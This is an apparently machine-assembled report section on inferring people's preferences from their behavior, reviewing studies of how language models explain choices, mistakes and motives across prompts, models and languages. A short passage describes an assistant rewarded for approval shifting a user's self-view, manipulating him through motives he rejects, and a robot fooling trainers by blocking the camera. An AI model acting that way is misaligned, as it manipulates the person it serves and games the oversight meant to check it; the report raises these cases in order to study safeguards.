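| A director wants a volunteer for Saturday | Puts his name forward | Drafts a polite refusal |
| His daughter has a match on Saturday | Schedules it if no work comes up | Blocks out the morning on Monday |
| He complains on Sunday that he missed it | Treats the remark as small talk | Concludes that its plan failed and tries a stronger one |

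Further facts could favor either account. Status explains less than it seemed to if he works just as hard on tasks that nobody will ever see, and more if he avoids weekend work that brings no credit. Each reading of the smoker also suggests a question to ask about him. Would he accept a contract that barred him from the office on weekends, at the same pay and rank? Is he relieved or restless when a canceled project frees a Saturday? Would he delete "seeks status" if the assistant's settings listed it among his goals?

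Deleting a line in the settings most directly expresses how he wants to be modeled, but it requires no sacrifice, so a man who only wanted to think well of himself would delete it too. Signing the contract would be stronger evidence because he would give up real opportunities. The answers might also show that both accounts are wrong, for instance if he is afraid of losing his job or goes to the office to avoid quarrels at home.

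The assistant can take its goals from the man and its predictions from whichever account predicts best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Saturday at home is worth 1 to him by his own account, and that getting a colleague to cover for him uses up a favor worth 0.2.

| Action | Chance he stays home, on his own account | Chance he stays home, on the status account |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.15 | 0.05 |
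| Remind him on Friday | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Arrange cover | 0.80 | 0.60 |

An assistant that took both the goal and the chances from his account would send the reminder, with an expected value of 0.70, rather than arrange cover, at 0.60. An assistant that took the goal from his account and the chances from the status account would arrange cover, with an expected value of 0.40, rather than send the reminder, at 0.10. If the status account predicts correctly, he would be home one Saturday in ten with the reminder and three in five with cover. An assistant that took both the goal and the chances from the status account would look for more weekend work.

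This division of labor works because "he works when a superior might notice" can describe a habit without naming a goal. It fails when the prediction is about what would satisfy him. If the status account correctly predicts that he would be miserable at home and bitter about the promotion he missed, the assistant can't treat that as just a fact about how to get him home.

He may also care how the assistant uses its predictions. Mentioning that the directors admire men who attend their daughters' matches might be the most reliable way to get him home. If he found out why the assistant had said this, he could reasonably object that it had pursued his goal by playing on a motive he rejects. Steiner's meta-preferences cover this objection because they concern the whole way a machine reasons about a person, including the goals it arrives at.

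### Flattering accounts

The man may endorse "I am failing at what matters to me" because it is more attractive to believe than "I want people to admire me". He may also be sincerely wrong about his motive, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were about why they chose a pair of stockings.

Steiner describes his position as aggressively third-person, meaning that a person's own story gains importance for an outside observer only if impersonal facts support it. He doubts that a preference can matter much if it barely helps to predict what someone does. So the man's love of his family has to explain something he does, such as driving home at midnight when his daughter is ill or turning down a better job in another city. If it explains nothing, the assistant should stop acting on it.

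Steiner doesn't say how to weigh the accuracy of a model of a person against that person's endorsement of it. He measures how well the model does by its predictive usefulness minus its complexity, both in bits, but he doesn't say how many bits endorsement should count for. An engineer who lets endorsement outweigh a small loss of accuracy will spare some people an insulting description, but will also describe others falsely because they prefer it.

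The definition of reflective endorsement helps a little because it requires the man to face the relevant facts. The assistant could show him that nothing was due on eleven of the fifty weekends and then ask again. He might change his account or defend it harder, and experiments could show which response is more common. Even a flattering account may be harmless as a goal, because if he wants to be a better father than he has been, the assistant has a good reason to help him become one. But the goal is harmful if he only wants to think of himself as a family man and resents the assistant for giving him free Saturdays.

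### Endorsement that moves

In Sunstein's hardest cases, people have no preference until a nudge gives them one. Mary starts by default on a cheap health insurance plan with limited coverage, likes it and doesn't switch. She would have liked an expensive plan with better coverage if she had started on that instead. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way, both think afterwards that they are better off.

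Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some options out. In his example, Gretchen likes the high-calorie meals in her office cafeteria, but when her employer puts salad and fruit at the front, she chooses those and likes them too. If she had hated the salad, the new layout would have failed the standard. Sugden thinks this concedes too much, because Thomas's judgment may not last. Shortly before the operation, he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgment depends on how someone presents the options, it can't determine how they should present them.

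What the man endorses could change in the same way. He might call himself a failing father on the Sunday after the match and an ambitious professional the morning after a promotion. Armstrong and Mindermann rejected people's assessments of their own rationality partly because of shifts like these.

Steiner would accept any answer from a machine that falls within a "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to a person, and he gives little weight to preferences that change with the order of the arguments. An assistant could follow this by asking the man at several different times. If he described himself as a failing father every time, it would act on that. If his answer kept changing, it would look for something he could accept in either mood, such as keeping Saturday mornings free and leaving the rest to him.

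People also want some of their changes of mind. *Conditional meta-preferences* points out that people often want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. Others want to believe something despite strong evidence against it, unless most of their friends turn against it. Someone who would honor the conditions about arguments and disasters but not the one about friends is making a judgment that the person who holds them might reject.

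There may be no compromise for Mary, because she has to start on some insurance plan. Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Both are sensible, but they base the decision on evidence about welfare or about other people rather than on Mary's endorsement.

An assistant that talks to the man every day can change what he endorses, as well as catch him in a particular mood. It might remark from time to time that he is a builder and that his family lives well because of his work. After a year, he might accept the status account and be content with it. If the designers reward the assistant for his approval, changing his view could be an easier way to get it than freeing his weekends. Sunstein raises the general worry by recalling the last lines of *1984*, in which the hero has come to love Big Brother.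 But Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who liked to phone his friends while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and who is now glad he stopped. A rule against ever changing what people endorse would forbid both kinds of influence.

Steiner compares changes in a person's preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognizable and perhaps a little more consistent, or it may reach the ocean, where people who started out very different end up alike and keep almost nothing of who they were. Designers could check for the second outcome. If a thousand users with different lives all come to endorse the same account of themselves after a year with the same assistant, the assistant's influence explains the agreement better than their values do. Steiner isn't sure the picture is right, because people sometimes change in sudden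 jumps. The check would also miss an assistant that led each user somewhere different.

Endorsement under pressure isn't reflective endorsement by definition, but this definition only helps if someone can detect the pressure. People base their approval on what they can see. Steiner recalls an experiment in which people training a robot to pick up a ball were fooled when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. A partial safeguard is to record the man's account of himself before the assistant starts work, and to have someone with no stake in the answer ask him again later. He could also say beforehand what should be allowed to change his mind, such as a good argument but not mere repetition, though a year later he might still be unable to tell which of the two had changed it.

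## Do models explain behavior as people do?

An assistant needs a first guess at why the man works weekends before it asks him about them, and a language model can supply one. Researchers can measure how closely such guesses resemble people's by asking a model and a group of people to explain the same behavior and comparing their answers. In the best-known comparison, the answers match very closely, but none of the people whose behavior is being explained makes a mistake.

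### Forty-seven choices between bags of candy

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) showed participants 47 choices between bags of candy. Every chosen bag contained a particular candy, X, and the participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked X. Someone who takes a single X over a bag of four other candies probably likes X a lot, but someone who takes a bag of X and three other candies over a bag with one candy may just want more candy.

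Jern and colleagues proposed that people make these judgments by inverting a model of choice, as in the calculation about Kasparov's queen move. Their model assumes noisy rationality and takes a bag's value to be the sum of its candies' values. Suppose β is 1, each of the other candies is worth 1 to the chooser, and the observer wants to know whether X is worth 4 or 1.

| Choice | Probability if X is worth 4 | Probability if X is worth 1 | Ratio |
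|---|---|---|---|
| X, over a bag of A, B, C and D | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10.5 |
| X, A, B and C, over a bag of D | 0.998 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The first choice multiplies the odds that the person loves X by about ten, and the second hardly changes them. Other participants ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies. Nearly anyone would take one shock instead of four, so a choice that was very informative about candy is much less informative about shocks.

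In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment on five language models in April and May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices, so the researchers presented all 1,081 possible pairs, asked which choice in each pair more strongly suggested a liking for X, and ranked the choices by how many comparisons they won. They asked either for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives the correlation between each model's ranking and people's, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

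| Model | Candies, with reasoning | Candies, immediate | Shocks, with reasoning | Shocks, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Among the shocks, people's rankings differed somewhat from the formula's, and the models' rankings tended to differ in the same way. GPT-4o's reasoned ranking correlated 0.87 with people's but at most 0.74 with the formula's. This is decent evidence for Armstrong's view that models absorb how people interpret behavior, since a model that had learned only the mathematics of choice should match the formula's ranking better than people's.

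The immediate answers seem to rely on a cruder rule based on how surprising each choice is. For candies, GPT-4o's immediate ranking matched how surprising the choices were (a correlation of 0.77) more closely than it matched people's ranking. Surprise is a fair but incomplete guide to preference. If someone takes X and A and leaves a bag of three other candies, the choice is surprising, but they may have made it because they wanted A.

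The models may have seen Jern and colleagues' data in training. Liu and colleagues argue that this could not have helped, because they shuffled the colors, the bags and the order of the choices, and asked about pairs instead of a full ranking. Shuffling makes it hard for a model to reproduce a memorized ranking, but it would not stop the model from applying principles learned from text, and psychologists have been publishing principles for this kind of inference since 1965. That possibility hardly matters for this report, because the hope was always that models had learned people's principles from text.

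A more serious limitation is that the task never requires anyone to identify a mistake. The chooser can see every bag, knows what is in it and takes the one they want. Nobody grabs the wrong bag, forgets that they hate licorice or eats candy they had sworn off. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the task fixes the planner and tests only whether the reward function can be inferred. A model could therefore score 0.97 on it and still be unable to tell a woman who eats cake because she likes it from one who is failing to keep to a diet.

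The score also measures agreement with people, not accuracy. Participants knew nothing about the chooser except the choice, so there was no true liking for X to check their rankings against.

### Nearly ten thousand gambles

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict choices that people had already made, so there was a right answer. The data cover 9,831 problems in which participants chose between two gambles, such as \$5 for certain or an even chance of \$10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers counted the gamble with the higher expected value, the average payout over many plays, as the rational choice.

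GPT-4o's predictions, made with step-by-step reasoning, correlated 0.94 with this standard, while people's choices correlated 0.48 with it. The predictions correlated 0.61 with people's choices. If every prediction and choice counts as either rational or not, the reported errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the worse gamble about 3 percent of the time and that people chose it about 26 percent of the time.

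The result held under several changes. When the researchers asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble, the correlation with expected value fell only to 0.85. When they asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, the correlation was 0.93. Giving the imaginary player an age and a sex made almost no difference. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much more human, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities when it answered immediately.

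In one variation, the researchers told GPT-4o that a monkey was choosing. The model's reasoned predictions became less rational, and their correlation with *human* choices rose to 0.63, from 0.53 to 0.55 when they said the chooser was a man or a woman.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible. Books, news articles and blog posts are edited to remove mistakes and bad logic, so a model is trained on text that is tidier than people's actual thinking. This is a guess, but it adds to the problem with championship chess, because editors clean up the reasoning after writers have chosen which actions to report.

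### Whether people make the same assumption

From the two experiments, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, falsely assume that others act rationally. If so, a model can explain behavior as people do and be wrong for the same reason. Its agreement with people would not be evidence against Churchland's complaint about folk psychology.

The conclusion is plausible, but "rational" means different things in the two experiments. The formula that fits people's candy rankings assumes only that people tend to take the better bag. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that their participants did not expect others to maximize utility perfectly. GPT-4o predicts choices between gambles almost as if people always took the better option, which is a much stronger assumption.

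Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, which would be necessary to show that people share the stronger assumption. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others would be closer to indifferent about risk than they really are. So people seem to err in the same direction as the models, but we don't know whether they err by as much.

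The prompt may also have pushed the models toward expected value. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received," which specifies the reward function and leaves a model that interprets it literally little reason to predict anything except the higher expected value. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) describes a different error. GPT-4o and a smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, received participants' age, gender, education and income and predicted their choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than people showed. GPT-4o therefore does not have one fixed theory of how people handle risk, since maximizing expected value would not produce this excess caution. Demographic details alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because age and sex changed nothing in Liu and colleagues' version.

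The prompt's bonus rule also shows how hard it is to call a choice irrational. The player receives a tenth of any winnings as a bonus, and a loss sets the bonus to zero. Take a choice between \$2 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing \$10. The gamble has an expected value of zero, so the rational choice by Liu and colleagues' standard is the \$2, which pays a bonus of 20 cents. But the gamble pays a bonus of \$1 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 50 cents. A participant who understood the rule and took the gamble would count as irrational despite earning more on average. The rule can explain only choices that involve possible losses, and psychologists have found systematic departures from expected value even when people can only gain. For instance, people often gamble on small chances of a large prize but turn down gambles they would probably win.

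An observer who assumes that people are more rational than they are can mistake their errors for preferences. Suppose a man takes a safe option with the lower expected value, and the observer is unsure whether he cares only about money or also about certainty. Suppose also that a man who valued certainty would make this choice 97 percent of the time. If a man who cared only about money would make it 26 percent of the time, through miscalculation or inattention, the choice favors "certainty" by less than 4 to 1. If the observer believes that such a man would make it only 3 percent of the time, as GPT-4o's predictions suggest, the same choice favors "certainty" by more than 30 to 1. An assistant that reasons this way will conclude from one mistake that the man values certainty, and may move his savings into safer investments.

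Liu and colleagues propose training separate models, one to match how people behave and one to match what people expect of each other. An engineer who wants to infer people's values from their behavior needs the first kind as the planner. Centaur, which learned from people's recorded choices, is an attempt at such a model. An engineer who wants to know which choices people would call mistakes needs the second kind, but the expectations it matches seem to be too generous.

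### Walking past the donut store

People don't assume that someone is acting rationally when they have a reason not to. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tested this with simple neighborhood maps of somebody looking for lunch. On one map, Alice walks toward the Vegetarian Cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. She made a mistake whichever place she wanted, since she stopped before reaching the cafe and an identical donut store was closer to where she started.

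Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, something $d$ steps away is worth its full value divided by $1 + d$. To see how this produces Alice's route, give the donut a value of 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, and the meal at the cafe a value of 4 when she eats it and another 4 one step later. (These numbers are invented.) When she sets out, the donut store is four steps away and the cafe is six:

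$$\text{donut: } \frac{10}{5} - \frac{8}{6} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{cafe: } \frac{4}{7} + \frac{4}{8} \approx 1.07$$

So she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the cafe is still two steps away:

$$\text{donut: } 10 - \frac{8}{2} = 6 \qquad \text{cafe: } \frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{4} \approx 2.33$$

Alice goes into the donut store, although the cafe is worth 8 to her in total and the donut only 2. Economists would call her naive, because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has the same tastes and weakness, but she foresees the change and takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the store.

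Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, degree of discounting and amount of random error. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably walked the observed route. The researchers then asked real people to explain the same routes.

In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the neighborhood, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations that the walker wanted some variety, enjoyed a long walk or simply preferred donuts.

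In the second, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Some mentioned temptation, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common. For example, they suggested that Alice might not have known about a closer donut store, or might have liked the farther one better. Beth's map now included a closed noodle shop on her way, and people suggested that she had set out for noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.

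A little background changed which mistake people saw in the same walk, or whether they saw one at all. Armstrong made the same point about Kasparov's queen, but relied on intuition rather than evidence from participants.

In the last experiment, 50 participants saw one person make three choices. The person went to the donut store twice and once took Beth's roundabout route to the cafe. Although donuts were chosen more often, 54 percent of participants inferred that the person preferred the cafe, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59 percent. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that people correct for temptation when they infer preferences.

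I think the result shows only that the participants were roughly divided. The reported margin of 7 points on the 54 percent already includes an even split, and if each participant answered once, the margin should be about 14. Even so, the participants did not all infer that what a person chooses most is what they like most. They disagreed about whether two visits to a donut store were lapses, although they had all seen the same three maps. A language model asked the same question would therefore have no single human answer to match, and could at best reproduce the division.

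Evans and colleagues judged their program by whether it agreed with people, because they assumed people are good at explaining simple, familiar behavior. They listed finding an alternative standard as a priority for later work.

### Tests of false belief

When researchers test whether language models can account for people's mistakes, the mistake is most often a false belief. In the classic test for children, from 1983, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to predict where the boy will look. Anyone who answers "the cupboard" has distinguished what the boy believes from what they themselves know.

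The early dispute about models concerned whether their correct answers meant anything. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, summarize it. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models scored well below people on tests of this kind. Scores then rose quickly, and Michal Kosinski was among those who presented the improvement as evidence that models could reason about other minds. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that trivial alterations to the stories could make the models fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also found that success was fragile, which suggested that models were relying on shortcuts. If the cupboard has a glass door, for example, the boy will see that the chocolate has gone, but a model that has read a hundred versions of the story may still send him to the cupboard. (How much models' answers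 vary with wording is a broader question, which the next section covers.)

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can infer values. The model reads what the boy wants and believes, then predicts what he will do. An assistant has to do the reverse and infer what someone wanted from what they did, while allowing for the possibility that they were misinformed.

Gelpí and colleagues gave GPT-4o that harder task. A person looking for a meal walks through a set of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. Restaurants are almost always open, but the person can only find out whether one is open by reaching a room from which it is visible. The person starts near the Chinese restaurant, walks past the rooms where the Mexican and Japanese restaurants come into view, sees that the Japanese one is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The natural explanation is that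 they wanted Japanese food most, did not know the Japanese restaurant was closed, and liked Chinese food better than Mexican.

The researchers had GPT-4o list 20 possible preferences, including that one, and gave each a starting probability of 5 percent. They then compared several ways of using the model to update those probabilities.

| Method | Probability of the natural explanation |
|---|---|
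| Ask directly | 1.2% |
| Ask with step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action | 3.7% |
| Reflexion, which adds rounds of self-criticism | 0.3% |
| Invert the model's predictions with Bayes' rule | 48.4% |

When asked directly, the models gave the correct preference a lower probability than they had before the person took a step. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food because that was where the person ended up. This is the same mistake as inferring what someone likes by counting their visits to the donut store. The models gave more weight to the destination than to the route, but only the route revealed the person's false belief.

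The last row of the table is essentially the inversion that Mindermann proposed, in which GPT-4o estimates how likely each move would be under each of the 20 preferences. Inversion raised the odds of the natural explanation about eighteenfold. When Gelpí and colleagues changed the story so that the Japanese restaurant was open, which makes turning away from it hard to reconcile with wanting Japanese food, inversion reduced the probability of that explanation to 0.3 percent. So GPT-4o had enough knowledge of how preferences and beliefs lead to actions, but asking it for the preference was a poor way to elicit that knowledge. Armstrong thought inversion was unnecessary, but he was wrong on this task, at least for this model.

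The success was limited, since more than half the probability went to other explanations even with inversion. The program's structure also helped, because it tracked what the person could see at each step and included a separate question about every preference. And the researchers used their own analysis of the story as the standard rather than a group of people's answers, so the result is evidence about whether GPT-4o can infer a preference behind a false belief, not about whether it does so as people do.

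A false belief is also easier to check for than a mistake like Alice's because an observer can tell the person the truth and see what they do, as with the woman's walnuts.

### What newer models add

The figures of 0.97 and 0.94 are for GPT-4o, an old model, and may not hold for its successors. Two more recent studies of decision-making test other models, but they examine what models choose for themselves rather than how they explain people's behavior.

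*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In one, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the color. The models picked the more common color almost every time, even when the split was only six to four, but people often picked the other one. As the odds improved, people raised their bets sharply, while the models changed theirs much less.

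If a model predicts other people by working out what it would do itself, better decision-making could make its predictions worse. GPT-4o's results fit that idea, because its choices for itself and its predictions for others were almost equally close to expected value. But among the models that Liu and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B made the least rational predictions and was also the worst at predicting people, with a correlation of 0.46. GPT-4 Turbo was among the most rational and the best at predicting people, at 0.64. More capable models could therefore be better at both making decisions and predicting people, but only a new test would show whether they are.

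Current models are not dispassionate maximizers in every setting either. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it described a routine replacement, and all twelve shifted in the same direction as people do.

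According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, such cues work on people by making quality matter more and price matter less. Among the ten models for which they could measure this, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model can therefore make the same choice as a person without weighing the same things. An engineer who asked such a model to put itself in a shopper's place might correctly predict what the shopper would choose but misjudge what the shopper cared about.

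Evans and colleagues' maps would make a better test of current models than any of this. The routes on them could reflect a preference, a false belief or a lapse, and people's answers already exist for comparison. A model would be explaining mistakes as people do if it attributed Alice's route to temptation when told her habits, and to ignorance or taste when not. But the original experiments, with three maps and a few dozen participants per question, are too small to show how close the match is, so someone would also have to rerun them with people.

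## Do the attributions hold across prompts, models and cultures?

Anyone who gives a language model the story of Alice's walk has to choose a model, a language and the wording of the prompt. According to the regress argument, each choice rests on a normative assumption. That matters only if the choices change the answer, which researchers can measure. An engineer can use any reasonable way of asking if they all lead to "she gave in to temptation", but if the answers differ, the prompt writer's choices determine how the model explains why Alice went into the donut store.

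Attributions can be stable but inaccurate, as they would be if a model put every mistake down to tiredness. They can also change for good reason. If a therapist and a critic really would explain the walk differently, a model should give different explanations when it answers as each of them.

### Rewording the question

*Talent or Luck* (2025) examines whether models attribute what happens to people to internal causes, such as talent, or external ones, such as luck. To test the effect of wording, the researchers introduced the same person as either "X, a" or "X, who is", followed by X's identity. Models typically chose the same attribution in 88 to 97 percent of cases. That is fairly stable, but the test was easy because few readers would notice the change in wording, and some attributions still changed with it.

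Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tested a larger change by running their prompts with and without a passage that gave the model a role in a psychology experiment. They found no significant difference.

Changing the method of asking matters far more than rewording the prompt. GPT-4o explained the walk past the restaurants much better when researchers worked backward from its predictions than when they asked it directly, and its candy rankings were much closer to people's when it reasoned before answering. An engineer could defend any of these methods in advance, so a model that passes a rewording test may still give answers that depend on which method the engineer chose.

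### Answering as someone else

Most of the evidence on assigned personas concerns values or blame. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models with nationally representative surveys. By default, the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the more recent models to answer from a particular country's perspective brought them closer to that country's survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. This shows that a persona can change which values a model expresses, but it doesn't show whether a persona also changes how the model explains a stranger's behavior.

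*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) comes closer to testing that question. Models read a personal story and judge the narrator as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 cultures. But they judge only whether the narrator is at fault, and two readers can both blame a man for missing his daughter's match while disagreeing about whether he wanted to be there.

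### Different models

In the two-person scenarios in *Talent or Luck*, Llama-3.3-70B and Aya-Expanse-8B relied on external causes for one of the two people, while Qwen-32B relied on internal ones. So a model's attributions may barely change when the prompt is reworded, yet still differ from those of an equally consistent model.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison of 32 models. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are cleaning one of them, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses that building, and the strike injures the workers. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

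Two psychology experts had rated the same questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 7,639 on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58 percent of the time, averaged over four ways of prompting. Its rankings of the people within each story correlated 0.63 with the experts'. Larger open models agreed with the experts more, though the models also differed in training.

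These are judgments of responsibility and blame, not of motive, but the gap between the two kinds of score may still matter for inferring values. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can get the order of blame roughly right while misjudging the level. An assistant deciding whether a lapse is likely enough to act on needs to get the level right.

### Before and after post-training

The comparison of two GPT-3 versions did not show whether post-training adds attributions or only makes them easier to elicit. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) supports the second possibility for false beliefs. The researchers tested Olmo2 models before any post-training and found that larger ones did better on false-belief stories. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes 2024 research in which models' internal representations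 of characters' beliefs became more reliable with both size and instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. So post-training seems to strengthen an ability that text prediction already produces.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) compares Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, but its internal analysis measures how the directions associated with safety and with reasoning about minds shift relative to each other. This doesn't show that tuning leaves the model's explanations of motive unchanged. A more direct test would describe the same thirty cakes to both versions and compare the probabilities they assign to "she likes it" and "she is giving in".

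Post-training might also make answers look more stable than they should. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, how often it would ideally like to feel various emotions. For calm, pleasant emotions, its answers in English were the maximum in all 100 runs, so the runs shouldn't be counted as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Hu and colleagues attribute this uniformity to training on human feedback, but they didn't test a version of the model without it.

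### "The type of person she is"

In a 1984 study, Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain everyday actions. Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.3 Culture* quotes some of the answers. Americans mostly referred to the person ("That's just the type of person she is"), while Indians more often referred to circumstances ("The man is unemployed"). The difference was larger among adults than among children, according to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, which fits the idea that people learn these habits as they grow up.

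An assistant would act differently on the two kinds of explanation. If the woman eats cake because she is self-indulgent, it might order her cake or lecture her, depending on how its designers built it. If she eats cake because the bakery is the only shop open when she leaves work, it should have a salad waiting for her at home.

These habits also appear in print. In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng found that English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the situation. A model that learns from both might follow one habit or the other depending on the language of the prompt.

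### Asking in Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT's answers were more holistic in Chinese, giving more weight to the surrounding situation, and more analytic in English. MIT Sloan, where Lu works, reports the same pattern for ERNIE.

Sun and Wang dispute this. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 short scenarios and gave them to eight models in both languages. Hu and colleagues used a single scenario, about an employee who keeps arriving late, and had GPT-4o and ERNIE rate ten possible causes 100 times in each language. Both studies measured explanations of behavior on a seven-point scale. The table gives differences in points and as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the answers.

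| Comparison | Difference in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Late employee, individual causes: English above Chinese | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Late employee, collective causes: Chinese above English | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Late employee, individual causes: ERNIE above GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Late employee, collective causes: ERNIE above GPT-4o | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Thirty scenarios, eight models: Chinese above English | 0.02 | 0.02 |
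| Thirty scenarios, Qwen only: Chinese above English | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Comparing values of *d* across studies is misleading because the spread of the ratings differs. Hu and colleagues had two models answer one question repeatedly, and the answers varied little, so a shift of a third of a point counts as a very large effect. Sun and Wang's ratings covered many different statements and varied more, so a shift of more than half a point counts as a medium effect. Only Qwen's shift is substantial in points. GPT and ERNIE also shifted significantly in Sun and Wang's experiment, but by less than 0.2 points and in the opposite direction from Qwen.

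Sun and Wang's design may have hidden a real effect. They asked the models to answer as an "average Chinese person", which could produce Chinese explanations even in English. In their published template, they also tell models not to assume unstated personality traits or environmental conditions, but this kind of test is supposed to detect those assumptions. Finally, they report one average score per model, so if some statements attributed behavior to the person and others to the situation, a shift from one explanation to the other would partly cancel out.

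Hu and colleagues' result, by contrast, goes in the same direction as the difference between people, but it rests on one story, and only ERNIE's ratings of individual causes changed with the language. On average, the models rated individual causes at least 1.6 points higher than collective ones in both languages, so switching to Chinese didn't change which kind of explanation they favored.

The effect of prompt language may also depend on whether the model is given a persona. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) studied symptoms of depression rather than motives. Prompting in the local language made models' choices of symptoms fit a culture better when they played someone from that culture, but worse when they matched symptoms to cultures without a persona.

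So translating the prompt is an unreliable way to get another culture's explanations. This stability isn't reassuring if Miller's result still holds, because a model that explains an action the same way in every language will give a different explanation from some of the people whose values it is used to study.

### Four prompts and three models

Suppose the woman adds a cake to her grocery order at eleven at night. An assistant asks three models, using four prompts for each, how likely it is that this was a lapse. All the numbers are invented.

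| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Reworded question | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Plain question in Chinese | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| "Answer as her therapist" | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

To separate the sources of disagreement, take how far each prompt's average is from the overall average of 0.47, square those distances, add them up and multiply by the three models:

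$$3 \times (0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.20^2) = 0.165$$

Doing the same for the models, and multiplying by the four prompts, gives

$$4 \times (0.15^2 + 0^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.180$$

The squared distances of all twelve answers from 0.47 add up to 0.355. Prompts therefore account for 46 percent of the disagreement and models for 51 percent. The remaining 3 percent comes from models reacting differently to the same change of prompt. A real study would also repeat each combination of prompt and model several times, because a model's answer can vary from run to run.

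Nearly all the prompt effect comes from the therapist prompt. Without that row, prompts account for 3 percent of the disagreement and models for 95 percent. The attribution therefore depends heavily on the prompt only if the therapist counts as another wording of the question rather than a different judge. Researchers can't determine from the measurement which prompts are reasonable variants of each other, so part of the extraction problem remains in how they measure it.

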